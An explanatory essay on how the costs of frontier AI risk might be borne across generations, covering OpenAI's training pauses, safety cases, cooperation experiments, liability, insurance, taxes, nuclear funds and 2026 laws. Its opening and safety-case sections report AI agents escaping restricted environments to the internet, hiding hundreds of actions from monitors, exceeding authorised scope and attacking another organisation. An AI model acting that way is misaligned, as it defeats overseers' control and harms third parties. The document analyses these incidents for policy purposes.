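OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores for its answers or actions. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got out to the internet, and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. During that pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape,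 move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

The September pause had option value because OpenAI learned something that changed what it did next. Outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the repairs made its systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) says OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Audit laws could require such claims to be verified.

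Bystanders gained most directly from these pauses, because the known incidents had harmed other organisations while models were still in training or testing. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Later users benefit only to the extent that the repairs last and other developers copy them.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People who would have used it that month lost the benefits, but the company could still release it later. It was the clearest case of a developer accepting a commercial cost because of a test result. However, a withheld model can still pass its faults on to its successors if the developer uses it to train or grade them.

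On 5 November the company released a different model that it rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access to follow within weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Later cohorts will benefit from every flaw that maintainers fix, and a longer delay would have left those flaws open for longer. This is a practical example of Sunstein's objection. The safety margin here comes from vetting customers, and it shrinks as more of them get access.

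### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

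Suppose a developer claims that a training run is safe because the model can't escape its environment, monitors would notice an attempt, staff would respond in time, and nobody could steal the weights. If the argument needs all four claims, the claims are independent, and the developer is 95% confident in each, it should be only 81% confident in the conclusion. Writing out the full argument makes this clear, whereas four separate reports of 95% confidence might reassure everyone. It also shows where more evidence would help most, though it can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. A company that writes and approves its own argument also has a strong reason to find it convincing.

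Applying safety cases to training would fill a gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only when they might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later were being tested internally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage, with restricted environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

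A safety case argues that a system is safe "in a given context". A case for one training run, or for one product and its present users, can be sound and still omit what happens when other developers train on the model's output, when customers can no longer do without the model, or when its successor is harder to monitor. None of the headings in OpenAI's September guidelines (technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents) refers to later cohorts. To protect those cohorts, a safety case would also have to state what the next generation of models will inherit from this one and who could correct it.

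## What could make each cohort pay for the risk it creates?

A developer could list everything later cohorts would inherit in a safety case and still have no reason to spend money on them. That reason has to come from people's concern for their successors or from rules that make neglect expensive. In experiments, this concern is common but achieves little unless a rule binds everyone.

### A game played across generations

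*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each takes between 0 and 20 units and earns five cents per unit. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five people. Otherwise, every later generation gets nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

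A selfish player takes 20 units, because anything left in the pool benefits only strangers who play later. If every generation takes 50, players can expect to take 250 in total over the whole game, compared with 100 if the first generation empties the pool.

When players chose freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool for that generation. Two had a full pool for the third generation, and none did for the fourth. In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

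A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose each of the five players has a 68% chance of cooperating by taking 10, and otherwise takes 20. A single defector raises the total to 60, so a group that chooses freely preserves the pool only if all five cooperate, which happens 15% of the time. A group that votes preserves it if at least three cooperate, which happens 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. At that rate, a vote preserves the pool 99% of the time.

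The vote had to bind everyone to work. In a third version, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two could take as much as they wanted. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound three.

With AI, nobody knows exactly how much risk is too much. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units, although it was always 40. They also recounted free choices as if they had been votes. These are the shares of groups that preserved the pool in simulations that reshuffled the players' decisions:

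| How the group decided | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 19% | 8% |
| Free choices recounted as votes | 33% | 56% |
| Actual vote | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, the improvement came mostly from people asking for less, but when they didn't, it came mostly from the counting rule, which stopped a greedy minority from deciding the outcome. The experiment doesn't show that voters leave a safety margin, because a group that took exactly 40 counted as a success, even though only a group that took 30 or less could have known it was safe.

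Rivalry within a generation may do more damage than indifference to the next one. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared people who decided alone for their generation with people who decided in groups of three, without talking to one another. In the first generation, 98% of those who decided alone took no more than half of what they could, but only 70% of those in groups did. If all three members have to hold back, the resource would be preserved about a third of the time at that rate. In practice, some people took very little and made up for the others.

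The preprint attributes the difference largely to pessimism about what others will do. Such pessimism is sometimes wrong. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an American study in which people thought 51% of others were willing to fight climate change, when the actual figure was 62%. Telling them the true figure raised their donations. AI developers might also hold back more readily if they knew their rivals wanted to, though some rivals may be as reckless as they seem.

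A developer that pauses alone is in the position of a bound player in the partial vote, so the experiments support rules that cover every developer. They are much weaker evidence of how people would vote on AI, because players gave up at most a dollar, no company lobbied them, and the next generation would exist whatever they did. Leaving units in the pool also clearly helped later players, whereas a slower release of AI could protect later people but also deprive them of medicines. Hauser and colleagues add that real future generations will include our relatives, will probably be richer and may have better technology.

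### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. This reason is too weak for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent five times as much expected damage.

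Companies give even less weight to harm that arrives late. A company that wants an 8% yearly return treats a $1 billion payment due in 50 years as a cost of about $21 million today, and the company may not exist by then. Legal time limits can remove even this small incentive. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Someone born in 2055 could not use these rules against the developer of a 2027 model, and nobody could collect anything after human extinction.

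The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the company ignores $9 billion of the expected loss. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, an extra $90 billion in damages for that accident would add the missing $9 billion to the company's expected costs. Under this rule, OpenAI might have owed Hugging Face far more than the cost of the clean-up. The proposal depends on judges being able to estimate how bad an accident might have been. It also depends on small accidents coming before large ones, so it does little about a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

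Some legislators want to reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms, even those caused by carelessness, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protection would not cover harm they caused intentionally or recklessly.

Compulsory insurance would make some money available even if an AI company went bankrupt, and insurers could charge careless companies more. But insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Insurers also have limited capital. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover about $16 billion for one accident. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost well over $100 billion, and the Japanese government took control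 of the plant's owner to keep it in business. Victims and taxpayers bear most of the cost above the insured limit, including some people not yet born when the accident happened.

### A tax on computing

A tax collects money before any harm occurs, so it can work even for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. Jones's idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research would take money from today's developers and, through higher prices, from today's users. If companies spent $400 billion a year on these chips, a 5% tax would raise up to $20 billion, or 20 times what Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI in their programme.

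Ideally, the tax would equal the expected harm. A training run that costs $1 billion and creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage should carry a tax of $100 million, or 10% of its cost. If the chance is one in a million, the right rate is 1%. Since nobody can measure chances this small, the government would have to guess the rate.

A chip tax also treats careful and careless developers alike. It charges for harmless uses, such as recommending films, and misses danger from better algorithms. A government could give rebates for computing used for monitoring or safety tests, but this would give companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Companies might also build their data centres in countries without the tax. The revenue would help later cohorts only if spending it on research reduced the risk, and the size of that reduction is the least certain number in Jones's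 model.

### Paying in advance

A government could instead require a developer to pay a deposit before a release. The government would return it with interest if no serious harm appeared within, say, 20 years. The money would be available even if the company later failed. But the developer could still lose no more than its deposit, and a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe would stop all but the richest companies from releasing anything.

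Advance funds are better suited to predictable costs. For AI, these might include withdrawing an old model, replacing the services that depend on it and watching for misuse of copies still in circulation. The cohort that benefited from the model would then pay to retire it.

The fund also has to grow as planned. To cover a $1 billion bill due in 50 years, it needs $141 million now if it earns 4% a year above inflation. If that $141 million earns only 2%, it will grow to about $380 million by then, and people alive at that time will have to pay the other 62%.

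### How well nuclear funds have held up

Nuclear power has the longest record of attempts to make one generation pay for the hazards it leaves to others. The 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste requires governments to "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations". It does not define an undue burden, so its practical effect depends on national financial rules.

American owners of nuclear reactors must save for decommissioning (dismantling a plant and cleaning up its site) while the plant is still earning money. After the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator found that the funds for about a quarter of the country's reactors were too small. Most of those plants still had years to run, so their owners had time to respond.

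A British fund has fared worse. In 2022 the National Audit Office reported that the expected cost of decommissioning one group of power stations had nearly doubled in real terms since 2005, to £23.5 billion. The fund's investments had not kept up, and the government added £5.1 billion in one year. Some of the taxpayers who paid were born after the stations opened, but they would have paid much more without a fund. Sellafield, where Britain made plutonium for its first nuclear weapons, never had a comparable fund, and in 2024 the Audit Office put the cost of cleaning it up at £136 billion.

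Setting money aside also doesn't help if nobody can agree how to spend it. From 1983, American utilities paid the federal government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to dispose of their nuclear waste, and the government promised to start collecting it by 1998. Political opposition stopped the planned repository in Nevada, so most of the waste is still at the power stations. The fund holds more than $40 billion, and taxpayers have separately paid utilities over $10 billion in compensation for the government's failure to collect the waste.

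Germany tried to allow for errors in the estimate. In 2017 its utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing and disposing of nuclear waste, including a premium of roughly a third in case costs rose. In exchange, the state took over the liability, so if the premium proves too small, later taxpayers will pay the difference.

These funds cover work that everyone knew would be needed and engineers could describe in advance, yet some estimates were still wrong by a factor of two. Estimates for an AI catastrophe fund would be based on much less information. Nuclear regulators also had the advantage that a reactor needs a licence and can't be moved abroad, whereas published model weights can be copied anywhere within minutes.

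### Representatives for people not yet born

All these instruments depend on governments that answer to living voters. Schmidt and Barrett argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) that institutions deserve special attention because they are powerful and tend to last. They cite bodies that represent future generations as one way to improve later people's lives.

Wales has had such a body since 2016. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider long-term effects, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their work and makes recommendations, which they must respond to but don't have to accept. The commissioner's best-known success was the cancellation in 2019 of a planned motorway around Newport that she had opposed. This is weak evidence of her influence, because the First Minister also objected to the road's cost.

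Politicians have more reason to abolish an office that represents future generations if it has more power to obstruct them. Hungary's parliament appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints and intervene in legal cases. Within four years, a new constitution abolished the office and gave its work to a deputy of the general ombudsman, with weaker powers. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay bills by asking for time to examine them, but parliament let the office lapse after one five-year term.

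Critics object that these bodies weaken democracy because future people can't choose their representative, correct a mistaken account of their wishes or vote the representative out. For AI, the representative might have to choose between delaying a release to make extinction less likely and allowing it to bring earlier cures, and could claim to speak for future people either way. A power to veto releases would thus give one official's opinion great weight. The objection is much weaker against a power to demand information or a short delay, since courts and central banks already limit what majorities can do immediately. Schmidt and Barrett also think the conflict with democracy is less clear-cut than it first seems.

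Ordinary democracy did well in experiments where players voted directly on how much to take, but Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide instead. Redistributing votes by age is not a reliable substitute, because in Pitsuwan's model giving the old an equal say always led to too little use of a new technology.

### What the laws of 2026 do for later cohorts

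Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most of its important duties begin in 2028. They fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 72 hours and pay for an independent audit every year. California and New York have similar laws, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits.

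The audits could help later cohorts by leaving them a record. An earlier text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. It also requires them to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. Such a model can pass faults to its successors before any customer sees it.

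However, the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan and the law's procedures, so a company with a weak plan could pass. TechNet, an industry group, objects that the law makes private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. That description is fair, because nobody can measure the risk they are assessing. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result.

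Another gap comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and likewise counts only harm from a single incident. This excludes harm that builds up over several generations of models, such as growing dependence or weaker tools for oversight.

The law also shifts very little of the cost back to the developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual sales for a company just above the revenue threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill gives harmed people no right to sue under it. They would have to rely on ordinary law, with its limits on late and very large claims.

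EU penalties are larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The power to order a withdrawal protects later users directly, as long as the company still controls the model.

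### Letters, pledges and accords

Other measures from 2026 are voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

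Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss, especially in models that a company uses only internally. They would protect later cohorts more if they could publish their findings without the company being able to remove them for it. A pledge alone can't guarantee these protections, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Coordination on the pace of development comes closer to the full vote in the experiments, but companies can't achieve it through separate promises.

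On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It brought in more of the leading companies than Amodei's proposal had, but with weaker commitments. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could ignore it when safety became expensive.

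Five days earlier, 26 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for binding rules. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) says they want AI to develop at an "intentional pace", with federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and safety decisions made by people free from pressure to maximise profit. Public findings would help later cohorts most, because developers could learn from one another's accidents. None of these laws, pledges or proposals would require developers to set money aside for harm that appears after they close.

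### The case against slowing down

Rules that delay AI also delay its benefits. About 31 million people die every six months. If a new system would prevent 1% of those deaths, a six-month delay means about 310,000 more people die. Counting only people alive now, the delay still prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 26,000. If the system would prevent a third of all deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by about 1 in 800. The case against delay is therefore strongest for systems that are close to large medical advances and whose risks would fall little with more time.

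Later cohorts can also lose from delay, because they would inherit less wealth and knowledge, and perhaps fewer defences against pandemics and other dangers. But Hauser warns, in discussing climate change, that some people may use hopes of a technological miracle as an excuse to avoid paying costs now. He also thinks AI could help design fairer rules between generations, but cautions that its energy demand could add to the problem.

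Opponents of regulation also argue that the cost would fall on the wrong companies. Large developers can more easily afford auditors and lawyers, so rules may protect them from smaller competitors. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. OpenAI may have done so to limit competition, or because it sincerely wants safety or prefers one standard over many. The Illinois revenue threshold spares small companies the most expensive duties.

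Competition between countries is the most influential objection in Washington. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Trump had warned states against regulating AI and pointed to the race with China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the risk to later cohorts might stay the same while the United States lost influence over how developers managed it. The partial vote gives this worry some support, since two unbound players out of five were enough to ruin most of the pools.

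The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A long national pause could let a rival take the lead. An audit or an incident report takes some staff time but barely affects the race. A developer that wants to sell in Illinois, California or New York also has to comply wherever it is based, and lawmakers estimate that those three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News. For a chip tax, the strength of the objection depends on the rate. A low rate would slow development very little, while a high one would drive it abroad unless other countries charged the same.
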